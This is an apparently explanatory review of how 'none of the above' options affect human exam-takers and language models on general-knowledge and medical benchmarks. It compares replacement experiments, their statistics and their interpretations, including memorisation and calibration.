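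A student asked for 17 × 24, with the options 402, 408, 414 and 426, can multiply the last digits, see that the answer must end in 8, and choose 408 without doing the rest of the calculation. If "none of the above" replaces 426, the student has to finish the calculation to be sure, because the true answer might be another number ending in 8.

The shortcut works again if NOTA replaces 408, because none of the remaining numbers ends in 8 and the student can reject them all without knowing the product. Frary's argument therefore depends on students not knowing whether the answer is on the list. He advises making NOTA correct on a reasonable proportion of the questions that include it, which would preserve this uncertainty. If NOTA were always the correct answer, students would stop being uncertain once they noticed the pattern.

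The false-belief objection is also hardest to avoid in calculation questions, because there are so many ways to get a wrong number. A student who forgets to carry a digit might arrive at 388. On the original question, the student would see that 388 isn't listed and have reason to check the working, but on a NOTA-keyed question the same student can choose "none of the above" and get the mark despite the mistake. Examiners can reduce this problem by using the results of common mistakes as distractors. A student who gets 388 will then probably choose it and lose the mark.

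### Questions that ask for the best answer

Frary and the critics agree that NOTA cannot be used when a question asks for the best answer. The other options in such a question may be partly right. The University of Minnesota's *How to Write Test Questions* gives the same advice but accepts NOTA for calculations.

A question might ask for the best way to travel from London to Edinburgh and offer train, coach, bicycle and canoe, with train as the examiner's answer. If NOTA replaces train, coach becomes the best way on the list, and it would be hard to justify marking a student wrong for choosing it. This problem doesn't arise when a question asks for 17 × 24, because 414 is still wrong after NOTA replaces 408.

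MedQA's questions have the same problem, so a model that picks the next most appropriate option after the correct answer has been removed may be following the instructions.

NOTA makes little sense in some other questions. Klapproth gives the example of a question about where researchers usually set the significance level, with the options "below 5%", "5%" and "above 5%". These cover every possibility, so NOTA could never be correct as a fourth option. If it replaced "5%", it would just mean 5%. Frary also warns against using NOTA after a negative question, such as one asking which option is *not* true.

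### What people learn from the test

Taking a test can help students remember the material, which gives teachers another reason to care about NOTA. WashU's *For better multiple-choice tests, avoid tricky questions, study finds* (2018) advises against the option partly because, when NOTA is correct, students may not need to retrieve the right information and they read a lot of wrong information.

Odegard and Koen found in 2007 that a multiple-choice test on passages people had read improved their later memory only when the correct answer was among the options. Jang and colleagues found the same with Swahili words when all the distractors were new. Students later translated 51% of the words from questions that had listed the correct answer, whether or not NOTA was a distractor. They translated 34% of the words from questions where NOTA was the correct answer, about the same as the 33% for words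 that hadn't been on the test.

The result changed when the list contained one familiar distractor, which was the correct translation of another word in the same group. Students then translated 36% of the words from NOTA-keyed questions and 28% of the untested words. The researchers concluded that students rejected the distractor by recalling which Swahili word it belonged to, and that this helped them remember that pair later. They call this strategy "recall-to-reject". It takes more effort than noticing that an option looks unfamiliar, although both lead to the same choice.

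Answering questions on an ordinary benchmark doesn't change what a model has learned, so the benefits and harms to memory don't apply. But the two ways of rejecting an option still matter. A model may choose NOTA because it has learned facts that rule out each distractor, or just because it rates the distractors as implausible.

### Comparing people with models

Students bring expectations from earlier exams. In the studies by Odegard and Koen and by Blendermann and colleagues, NOTA was correct about half of the time it appeared. Little points out that NOTA is correct less often in real exams, which may be why participants avoided it. A student who has learned that NOTA is usually wrong has good reason to want strong evidence before choosing it. Models may have picked up a similar expectation from exam questions in their training text, but experiments on people can't show whether they have.

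People can also change their expectations during a test. Klapproth mixed NOTA-keyed and NOTA-distractor questions partly because students might otherwise have discovered that NOTA was always correct. A person who took the fully altered MMLU test might do better towards the end just by noticing this pattern. A model usually couldn't improve this way, because researchers usually give it each benchmark question separately.

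The size of the drop does not reliably distinguish a model from a person either. OpenAI's o3-mini lost 24 points when NOTA replaced the correct answer in every English MMLU question. That is more than Jang's students lost in any experiment, but less than the 26- and 31-point gaps between Klapproth's groups. Those students answered different questions under different conditions, and some of their losses came from choosing NOTA when it was wrong. In a fair comparison, people and models would answer the same questions, with NOTA correct in the same share of them. None of these studies did that.

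## Replacement experiments on general-knowledge benchmarks

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test of "none of the above" (NOTA) on language models, using it to replace the last option of every MMLU question. NOTA was therefore correct on about a quarter of the questions. They tested four of Anthropic's models, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models had been trained only to predict text, and they answered with a single letter.

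Accuracy fell sharply, and calibration got worse. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are correct. The largest model was well calibrated on ordinary questions, but it gave "none of the above" (NOTA) too little probability and chose it too rarely. Each prompt included five solved examples. Raising the number to 20 didn't help, although NOTA was probably the right answer in about five of them.

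The same models did much better when the researchers showed them one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. So it had some ability to judge an option on its own, but didn't fully use it when NOTA was on the list. But rejecting a whole list is harder than rejecting one option. A model that correctly rejects each distractor 90% of the time will reject all three only 73% of the time, if its errors are independent.

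### Replacing every correct answer

Sánchez Salido and colleagues made a more drastic change in 2025, replacing the correct answer to every question with "None of the other answers". They tested 16 models on two sets of questions, each in English and Spanish. They kept 13,346 questions from MMLU for the first set. The second was UNED-Access 2024, an unpublished set of 1,003 university-entrance questions in 11 subjects, which professional translators translated from Spanish into English.

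On average, the models lost 57% of their original score on the English MMLU and 50% on the private questions. The table gives accuracy in each set's original language.

| Model | MMLU, original to NOTA-keyed | Relative drop | Private set, original to NOTA-keyed | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% to 60% | 17% | 77% to 65% | 16% |
| o3-mini | 89% to 65% | 27% | 93% to 79% | 15% |
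| GPT-4o | 84% to 58% | 31% | 84% to 69% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% to 40% | 53% | 89% to 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% to 30% | 62% | 77% to 41% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% to 9% | 86% | 68% to 10% | 85% |
| Mean of all 16 | 66% to 30% | 57% | 69% to 38% | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini were 3 points apart on the original MMLU and 25 points apart on the altered version. Part of the larger gap probably comes from the prompt, which told the models to reply only with a letter. o3-mini is a reasoning model, so it could still work through a problem before replying, but Claude couldn't. On elementary mathematics, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 98% to 95%, while Claude's fell from 90% to 30%. Claude could probably recognise the right number on a list but had no chance to calculate it and notice that it was missing. It is unlikely to have memorised the answers to such simple sums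 without being able to do them.

DeepSeek-R1-70B had the smallest relative drop, which the researchers took as a sign of stronger reasoning. But its original scores look too low. On the English elementary mathematics questions, it scored 41% with the correct answer on the list and 73% after NOTA replaced it. Removing the correct answer can't have improved its arithmetic, but the instruction to reply with a letter may have stopped it from reasoning on some of the original questions. Elhady and colleagues found a similar weakness in a smaller model of the same family, which scored 56% on MMLU when it answered directly and 86% when it wrote out its reasoning. If something like this lowered DeepSeek-R1-70B's original score, its drop is smaller than it should be.

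### The memorisation argument

The 2025 preprint interprets the drop as a measure of memorisation. The argument goes like this:

1. A model may have learned to associate a benchmark question with the words of its correct answer.
2. On the original question, the model can pick the option it associates with the question, without judging whether the others are wrong.
3. "None of the other answers" has no such association with any particular question.
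4. To choose it correctly, the model has to reject every other option, which takes understanding.
5. The models that lose the most are therefore the ones that relied most on memory.

The fourth step is doubtful because memory can also help a model reject all the listed options, as remembering "won" does in the currency question. Replacing the key only makes a model fail if it uses its memory to compare the listed options without checking whether the remembered answer is among them. That is a fault in how the model chooses, and a model could have it without having seen the question before.

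If models did well on MMLU mainly because they had seen its questions, they should have done worse on the private questions, which they had never seen, and replacing the key there should have lowered their scores only slightly. Instead, they averaged slightly more on the private originals than on MMLU, and lost half of that score when the key was replaced. The mean drop was 36 points on MMLU and 31 on the private set. Even if memorisation explained the whole difference, it would account for only about 4 of the 36 points, and the different subjects in the two sets could produce a gap of that size on their own.

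The models had surely met the same facts in textbooks, even if they had never seen the private questions. But people also use facts they learned from textbooks to answer most exams.

If memorisation explains the drops, scores should fall less on translated questions, which models are less likely to have seen word for word. The preprint's abstract reports larger drops in the original language, but in its results the average drop was slightly larger in translation for both sets. The mean relative drop on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and on the private set it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English. On MMLU, eight models had a larger relative drop in English and eight in Spanish. These differences are too small and mixed to support the memorisation argument.

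The lowest scores are also hard to explain by memory alone, because a model that only lost the use of its memory would still get about 25% by guessing. Six of the 16 models scored below that on the English MMLU, between 3% and 18%. The preprint suggests that models may have learned to avoid NOTA because exam writers often include it but seldom make it the correct answer. This is also a kind of memory, but of the option rather than the question, so it should lower scores as much on unseen questions as on familiar ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's results fit this well, since it scored about the same on both altered sets. Best-match choice also predicts low scores, and the results can't distinguish it from learned avoidance because NOTA was always the correct answer in this experiment.

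The kind of question does seem to matter. On the private set's mathematics questions in English, o3-mini had a chance-corrected score of 0.98 both before and after the change. On literature, its score fell from 0.65 to 0.05, barely better than guessing. The model had seen neither set of questions, so memorisation can't explain why only the literature score fell.

These results don't rule out that models have memorised MMLU. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for signs of memorisation in six models and flagged 72.5% of the sampled MMLU questions on average. Rewording questions to refer to things indirectly lowered average accuracy by 20 points in law and in ethics, and by less in other subjects. Some of that loss may reflect harder wording. But rewording tests memorisation more directly than replacing the correct answer, since the correct answer stays on the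 list, and it lowered MMLU scores by much less than the 36 points lost with NOTA.

The researchers are more guarded in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, a later summary of the journal version (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026). They write that question difficulty seems to matter more than whether models have seen the questions before. They now call the differences between languages minimal, and they describe the larger drop on MMLU as a partial effect of contamination, meaning the presence of test questions in training text. They still hold that the change blocks recall and exposes a weakness in reasoning by elimination.

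The preprint also reports that original accuracy predicted a model's robustness better on the private questions than on MMLU. The correlation between original accuracy and relative drop was −0.78 on the private set in Spanish and −0.47 on the English MMLU. With only 16 models, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

### NOTA as the right answer and as a wrong one

Tam and colleagues give an example of a wrong answer. The question asks which of four molecules are steroids: testosterone, triglycerides, progesterone and DNA. The correct option, "testosterone and progesterone", was replaced with NOTA. GPT-4o chose the option that listed testosterone, progesterone and DNA. When asked separately, it said that DNA is not a steroid, which was enough to rule out that option. It may have chosen the option because it was the closest to the right answer.

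Researchers tested 28 models on MMLU questions that they judged suitable for replacing an answer option with "none of the above", and asked the models to think step by step before answering. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions, 35.0% when "none of the above" was the correct answer and 67.4% when it was a wrong option.

Their headline figure, a fall of 30–50%, is in percentage points. Twenty of the 28 models fell by that much, and the falls across all models ranged from 16 to 60 points. On average, models lost 53% of their original score, close to the 57% that Sánchez Salido and colleagues found with a different selection of models.

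All 28 models scored lower on NOTA-distractor questions than on the originals, though the loss was small. A model that always chose the best-matching option would have lost no marks there, as in the worked example, so the models must have treated NOTA as a real possibility at least some of the time and sometimes chosen it wrongly. The large gap between 35.0% and 67.4% still suggests that they required too much evidence before choosing NOTA, or that they had trouble noticing that the correct answer was missing. These two explanations can't be separated using accuracy alone, and the researchers don't report how often each model wrongly chose NOTA.

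Models with similar original scores could react very differently. Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemma-2-9B both got 80.2% of the original questions right, but on the NOTA-keyed ones Claude 3 Haiku got only 20.6% and Gemma-2-9B 38.5%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 2 points below Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the original questions and 13 points above it on the NOTA-keyed ones. The ranking of models on NOTA-distractor questions was almost the same as on the original questions.

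Because these models could write out their reasoning, the results also help show how much the letter-only prompt mattered in the other study. Three ordinary models appear in both studies.

| Model | Drop in points, letter only | Drop in points, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 38 | 38 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 39 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 43 | 39 |

The two studies selected different sets of questions and worded the option differently, so their results may match partly by luck. But asking these models to think step by step doesn't seem to have been enough to solve the problem. They may have used the extra text to argue for the best remaining option without checking whether it was right. The reasoning model o3-mini did much better on calculations.

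Randomness in the models' answers doesn't explain the drop either. Temperature controls how far a model departs from its most likely next word. GPT-4o mini lost 41 points at a temperature of zero and 42 points at two higher temperatures.

### Subjects and wording

Tam and colleagues found the largest drops in business ethics (48.1 points), marketing (46.8) and international law (45.5), and the smallest in college mathematics (14.6), global facts (15.0) and high school mathematics (20.1). These figures are from the published version. The body of their earlier preprint gives 66.3% for business ethics and 18% for college mathematics, which contradicts the preprint's abstract.

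They attribute the pattern to how a solver reaches the answer. In mathematics, it can calculate a result and then look for it on the list. In business ethics there is nothing to calculate, so it has to make a best-match choice by comparing the options, and one of them will always look better than the rest. This explanation agrees with o3-mini's results in mathematics and literature.

The results only partly fit that explanation. Scores fell more in elementary mathematics (31 points) than in high school US history (26 points). Global facts had the second-smallest drop, although it tests facts, not calculation. The size of a drop also depends on the starting score. Models of that period already did badly on college mathematics, so they had fewer points to lose. Giving each subject's drop as a percentage of its starting score would have been a useful check.

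The wording of the option mattered as well. The researchers tried four phrasings on NOTA-keyed questions with three models.

| Wording of the option | Llama 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer not found | 13% | 22% | 38% |
| No valid options | 22% | 34% | 41% |
| None of the options given is correct | 26% | 36% | 49% |
| None of the above | 32% | 32% | 48% |

Llama's score more than doubled from the worst wording to the best, although the questions and the remaining options were the same. All four wordings require the same knowledge, so the differences must come from how readily a model picks each one. All three models chose "answer not found" least, possibly because it reads more like an error message than an answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 50% with "none of the above" in the main experiment and 32% here, so the settings were probably different, and it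 is safest to compare the scores for these four wordings only with each other.

Tam and colleagues also tested models on a task outside exams, sorting customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories, or into "other" if none applied. The test also included 500 remarks unrelated to banking. GPT-4o mini put 85% of those remarks in "other", far above its 49% on NOTA-keyed questions, as one would expect if a model rejects poor options more easily than plausible ones. But Gemma-2-27B put only 6% there, against 45% on the exam questions, so its tendency to reject a list evidently didn't carry over from one task to the other. Training can also change this tendency. One small model's score on NOTA-keyed questions rose from 29% to 58% after further training on NOTA questions.

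### Replacing an option at random

Elhady and colleagues designed WiCkeD, which replaces a random option with NOTA, as a simple way to make old benchmarks harder. A classifier marked some questions, including about 20% of MMLU, as asking for the best of several defensible answers, and the researchers left these unchanged. They ran 18 models on six benchmarks, with five solved examples in each prompt so that the models would usually see NOTA as the correct answer at least once.

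Average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 58.5%, and individual models lost between 7 and 20 points. Models with at least 70 billion parameters lost about as much as those with fewer than 10 billion. Some rankings changed considerably. Qwen2.5-7B was only 2 points behind Llama-3.1-70B, a model ten times its size, on the original benchmarks, but 12 points behind on the altered ones.

A drop of 12 points sounds mild next to the 36 and 39 points in the other two studies. But WiCkeD's figure is an average that also includes NOTA-distractor questions and unchanged ones. The overall drop is

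(share of NOTA-keyed questions × drop on them) + (share of NOTA-distractor questions × drop on them)

On MMLU, WiCkeD altered about 80% of the questions. With four options, a quarter of those are NOTA-keyed, so about 20% of all questions are NOTA-keyed and 60% have NOTA as a distractor. The models lost 11.7 points on average. Under the simplest assumption, that NOTA does no harm as a distractor, the whole loss would come from the NOTA-keyed questions, and the drop on those would be 11.7 / 0.20, or about 59 points.

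That is probably too high, because Tam and colleagues found that NOTA does some harm as a distractor. If models lost the same 6.4 points on WiCkeD's NOTA-distractor questions, those questions would account for 0.60 × 6.4, or 3.8 points of the total. The remaining 7.9 points would imply a drop of about 39 points on NOTA-keyed questions, almost exactly the average that Tam and colleagues measured directly. The models and prompts were different, so the close match is partly a coincidence, but the two studies don't conflict in the way their headline figures seem to.

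For some models and benchmarks, the losses cannot all come from NOTA-keyed questions. Qwen2.5-7B lost 25.7 points on MMLU. Getting every NOTA-keyed question wrong would account for at most 20 of those points, so it must also have lost marks on questions that still contained the right answer. In MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, about 9% of the questions are NOTA-keyed. The average loss of 6.2 points would require a drop of about 70 points on those questions, but the models scored 50.5% on the originals, so NOTA must have drawn models away from correct answers here too.

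Qwen2.5-7B may have fallen behind in the new rankings because it chose wrong answers when the right one was missing, or because seeing NOTA in the examples led it to choose NOTA too often, even when the right answer was present. The difference matters to users, and separate scores for questions with and without a right answer among the options would show which happened.

The results with chain-of-thought prompting are harder to use because the detailed tables in the appendix don't match the averages in the main text. In the main text, 14 models lost an average of 5.2 points on MMLU and two related benchmarks when they wrote out their reasoning and 5.6 points when they didn't, so reasoning seems to have made little difference. But the main text gives the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B a loss of 1.7 points with chain of thought, while its scores in the appendix imply a loss of about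 13. The two sets of figures also differ on which of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini lost 4 points and which lost 8, though both put the average loss for the study's three commercial models at 6.6 points. It seems safe to conclude that written reasoning didn't remove the drop, but not which models it helped.

### Newer models

These scores all come from models that were current in early 2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced several times. Tests from 2026 don't repeat the MMLU experiments on newer models, but some address a similar question.

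The closest experiment is in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, which used QuALITY's questions about long passages. It included "none of these" as an option on every question and removed the correct answer from 40% of them. The models had to answer directly, with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level. The table shows results for some of the 11 models.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Chose "none" when it was correct | Chose "none" when it was wrong |
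| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 90% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92% | 88% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 88% | 76% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 56% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 44% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 62% | 27% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised that the answer was missing in nine cases out of ten, even without written reasoning. Its more common error was to reject a list that did contain the answer, so the older models' strong reluctance to choose "none" has gone, at least on this test. The weaker models still chose a wrong answer for between 38% and 56% of the questions with the correct answer removed. Qwen2.5-7B noticed more missing answers than gpt-oss-120b, but only because it chose "none" more often overall. Measured by d′, gpt-oss-120b was better at distinguishing lists that contained the answer from lists that didn't.

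Rejecting every option may be easier on reading questions than on MMLU questions, because the passage contains the information a model needs to check each one. The difference between Gemini 3.8 Flash's 90% and o3-mini's 65% is therefore not good evidence of progress. Comparisons on the same test are sounder, and they show that newer Gemini models are better than older ones at detecting that the correct answer is missing. However, the 2026 video models in *When No Answer Is Correct* still gave NOTA almost no probability.

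In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked each of ten models to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then gave the model its own question to solve. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.13.

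The standard errors are 0.15 to 0.21, so only the widest gaps between models mean much. A low score can mean that the model failed to choose NOTA on a sound question, or that it left a correct option on the list when it rewrote the question, in which case picking that option would be right. The researchers found few malformed outputs, but a well-formed question can still have the wrong answer marked as correct. If the questions were mostly sound, then GPT-5.2 often failed to reject a list that it had just written to contain no correct answer. It can hardly have memorised these questions, since they didn't exist until it wrote them.

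## Replacement experiments on medical examination questions

A doctor sometimes has to conclude that none of the diagnoses under consideration is right, so a model that rarely picks NOTA looks more worrying in medicine than in a general-knowledge test. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested for this weakness using medical licensing questions from MedQA. Scores dropped, which they interpreted as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning about patients.

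### The test on 68 questions

Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct answer in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the test used the 68 for which this option was clearly correct. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions.

| Model | Correct, original | Correct, NOTA-keyed | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
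| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

Three rows list two possible models because the article's text and table assign the middle three drops to different models. The drops are differences in percentage points, although the researchers call them "relative". The actual relative drops range from 10% to 47%.

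The confidence intervals also have a problem, because they seem to come from a set of 74 questions rather than 68. The interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points, or 2/74 to 14/74, and all the other endpoints are also multiples of 1/74.

DeepSeek-R1's loss of six questions is about the smallest that such a short test can detect. The researchers report it as significant under the McNemar test, which uses only the questions that a model got right in one version and wrong in the other. In the exact form of that test, a net loss of six is significant at the 5% level only if no question went from wrong to right after the change.

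The larger drops are better supported. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of replacement in 1,259 MedQA questions. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 83% to 42%, almost the same as its fall from 81% to 43% on the 68 questions.

### Should reasoning leave the score unchanged?

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same, and that a drop in performance would suggest pattern matching.

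This holds for a solver that works out the answer before looking for it on the list, but not for one that reasons by comparing the options. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes one of the questions, about a newborn whose foot turns inward. The condition usually clears up by itself, and the original correct answer was "Reassurance". Cocchieri and colleagues print what seems to be the same question. In their version, the foot straightens when the doctor tickles it, and the other options are a brace and two kinds of surgery.

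A doctor could reason from that detail that waiting is better than a brace. Once "Reassurance" is removed, the doctor also has to decide that a brace would be wrong, not just second best. That requires judging how good a treatment must be to be acceptable, and someone who ranks treatments well could still be bad at this. The wording makes the task harder because the question asks for the "most appropriate" next step, which suggests only a ranking.

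The experiment had no questions where NOTA was a wrong answer, so a model that chose NOTA whenever it was unsure would have looked like the best reasoner. No clinicians took the altered test. The clinician who checked the questions only had to confirm that NOTA was right, which is easier than choosing it unprompted. Students lost between 3 and 17 points in the Swahili experiments, and it would help to know how many points doctors would lose on this test.

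An unchanged score wouldn't prove that a model was reasoning either. Cocchieri and colleagues showed GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, only the four options of the newborn question. They told it that the question came from MedQA and that it had been trained on that dataset, and asked it to recall the answer or guess. It worked out that the question was probably about inward-turning feet and chose "Reassurance". A model that can do this could also notice that "Reassurance" is missing and choose NOTA without reading the patient's description.

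Still, Bedi and colleagues have a good reply to these objections. The models had answered most of the original questions correctly, so neither hard questions nor ignorance of medicine can explain the drop. Llama-3.3-70B got at least 26 questions wrong that it had previously got right. The two reasoning models lost the least, as one would expect if the altered questions demand more reasoning. These results strongly suggest that something is wrong with how the models answer, but it is less clear whether the fault lies in their medical reasoning or in how they treat the list of options.

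### The same questions in other formats

Cocchieri and colleagues gave models the same MedQA questions in several formats. In one, the model had to answer without any options. In another, it saw the original options and had to name the three wrong ones.

| Model | Original | No options | Name the three wrong options | NOTA-keyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 94% | 90% | 94% | 72% |
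| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 89% | 83% | 58% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 83% | 74% | 42% |
| MedGemma-4B | 66% | 73% | 43% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 68% | 37% | 11% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 89% of the questions correctly without seeing any options, but scored only 58% when it was given options and "none of the above" was the correct one. If it had worked out its own answer first and then looked for it on the list, it should have scored about 89% there too. Most of the lost marks therefore seem to come from how the model uses the options rather than from a lack of medical knowledge.

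The scores without options may be somewhat too high. Another language model judged the free answers, mostly by matching them to the listed options. It accepted "antihistamine drops" as a match for "Ketotifen eye drops", although the answer gave a different drug as its example. The two smallest models in the table scored higher without options than with them. Cocchieri and colleagues think the distractors misled these models, but lenient marking could also contribute. Marking would have to be very lenient to explain the gaps of 31 points for Gemini and 41 for Llama.

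GPT-5-mini could name the three wrong options 94% of the time. But a model can do this by picking the best option and listing the other three, without judging whether each is wrong on its own, as NOTA requires.

The table also weakens the point about reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, lost 33 points, about as much as the ordinary models in the 68-question test. It had a small reasoning budget, whereas GPT-OSS-120B had a medium one and lost 19 points. Only the ordinary models' prompts included an explicit instruction to choose NOTA if no other option was correct, so the reasoning models might have done better with the same instruction.

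MedGemma-4B is a version of Google's Gemma-3-4B with extra medical training. It beat Gemma-3-4B on the original questions and when the options were removed, yet it chose NOTA less than half as often. A score of 5% is far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may teach a model to assume that one of the options is always correct. The evidence is mixed, since one of the two other medical models they tested did slightly better than the model it was built from on MedQA questions where NOTA was the correct answer.

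Another result suggests more directly that models avoid NOTA when they are unsure. With the question hidden, GPT-5-mini picked the key 44% of the time from the original options, but only 3.5% of the time when the key was NOTA. Random guessing would get 25% on both. GPT-5-mini behaves like the partial eliminator in the worked example that never guesses NOTA. The prompt may exaggerate this avoidance, because a model trying to recall a MedQA answer has no reason to recall NOTA.

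Guessing would also help explain why replacing the correct option with NOTA lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 38 points on MedMCQA, a set of short questions from Indian medical entrance exams, but by 22 on MedQA. The model answered only 76% of the MedMCQA questions correctly when given no options.

### Changing what the replacement option says

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, dispute the pattern-matching explanation and cite Bedi and colleagues as an example of it. They tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of difficult real cases from the journal *JAMA*, which ask "What would you do next?" They replaced the correct answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

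On the *JAMA* cases with three distractors, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half of the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. The older GPT-4o chose "None of the above" 30% of the time. The cases and distractors were the same throughout, so a failure to reason about the patient can't explain why GPT-5.2's score halved. Guo and colleagues conclude that models are less willing to choose options that give them less authority.

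A simpler explanation is that the three options mean different things. If GPT-5.2 can identify the right treatment and detect that it isn't listed, marking "I don't know" as correct rewards a false statement, though choosing a wrong treatment would be worse. The problem is worse in *When Confidence Fails* (2026), which replaced the correct option in 500 MedMCQA questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", because deleting an option removes no information about the patient.

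Guo and colleagues also ran a version that offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know" and explained in the prompt when to use each, which better tests whether models express uncertainty. On average, the 17 models chose a wrong treatment or diagnosis on 52% of the MedQA questions and 71% of the *JAMA* cases, and "I don't know" on only 9% and 5%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

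They also report that the gap between accuracy on the original questions and on the altered ones grows with model size, and call it a "humility deficit". Some of that growth occurs because the smallest models scored close to chance on the original questions, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

### Med-HALT and the effect of chat training

Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2023) applied the replacement test to medical questions two years before Bedi and colleagues did. In *Med-HALT*, they replaced the correct answer with "None of the above" in 18,866 questions from medical exams in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States, and asked models to justify their choice. They intended the test to measure hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible but false statements.

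OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose NOTA on 28% of the questions and its predecessor Text-Davinci on 64%. Meta's Llama-2-70B did best, with 78%. Pal and colleagues don't give scores on the original questions, so these results can't show a drop in accuracy. They also report a score that deducts a quarter of a mark for each error, but some printed averages exceed the maximum their formula allows, so the plain accuracies are safer to use.

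Llama-2-7B, a far smaller model, scored 69%. Its chat version got only 40% of ordinary MMLU questions right in the tests by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, so Llama-2-7B is unlikely to have ruled out every distractor in more than two-thirds of these medical questions. More likely it favoured NOTA, and testing it on questions with NOTA as a wrong option would have shown this.

The chat versions of the Llama-2 models, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, did far worse.

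| Llama-2 size | Base model | Chat version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 69% | 31% |
| 13B | 74% | 33% |
| 70B | 78% | 15% |

The marking program couldn't read about a quarter of the 70B chat version's replies, and Pal and colleagues counted these as wrong. The 7B chat version had no such errors, so formatting doesn't explain its loss of accuracy. The extra training probably made the models less likely to choose NOTA, since it is unlikely to have erased half of a model's medical knowledge.

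This fits a suggestion by Guo and colleagues, which they didn't test, that training on human feedback makes models give an answer too readily. Such training can't be the whole cause, because the models that Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022 also chose NOTA too rarely, and those models had learned only to predict text.

### MetaMedQA: missing answers and unknown ones

*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the MetaMedQA test. Metacognition means awareness of what one knows. The test mixes ordinary medical questions with 115 whose correct answer is "None of the above" and others that can't be answered, where the model should say so. Models must also give a confidence score with each answer.

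The mixture removes the reward for always choosing NOTA, since NOTA is the keyed answer for only about 8% of the 1,373 items. It also distinguishes failing to notice that the answer is missing from failing to notice that the question has no answer, which a single replacement option does not. Griot and colleagues tested twelve models and found that they kept giving confident answers when the correct option was absent. Their measure for the missing answers is recall, or hit rate, which needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate.

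*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test on two newer OpenAI models, one small and one large.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on all questions | 56% | 85% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 91% |
| Recognised a missing answer | 19% | 68% |
| Recognised an unanswerable question | 26% | 56% |

GPT-5.5 still failed to detect about a third of the questions with a missing answer and almost half of the unanswerable questions, and it remained highly confident when it was wrong. But it was far better than GPT-4.1 nano at everything, including matching its confidence to its chance of being right. This counts against the idea that a larger model only gets better at questions whose answer is on the list. However, the two models differ in age as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the improvement.

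### What follows for clinical use

Bedi and colleagues argue that a system whose accuracy falls from 80% to 42% when a pattern changes would be unreliable in a clinic, where unfamiliar cases are common. They recommend using such models only in supporting roles, with human oversight.

Both versions of the test gave the same symptoms, history and test results, and only the list of answers changed, so the experiment can't show how a model would handle an unusual patient. It is more relevant to software that makes a model choose from a fixed list, such as likely diagnoses from another program. If the right diagnosis isn't on the list, the models in these studies would often pick a wrong one, and MetaMedQA suggests that they would express high confidence in it. A designer could reduce that risk by asking the model for its own diagnosis before showing it the list.

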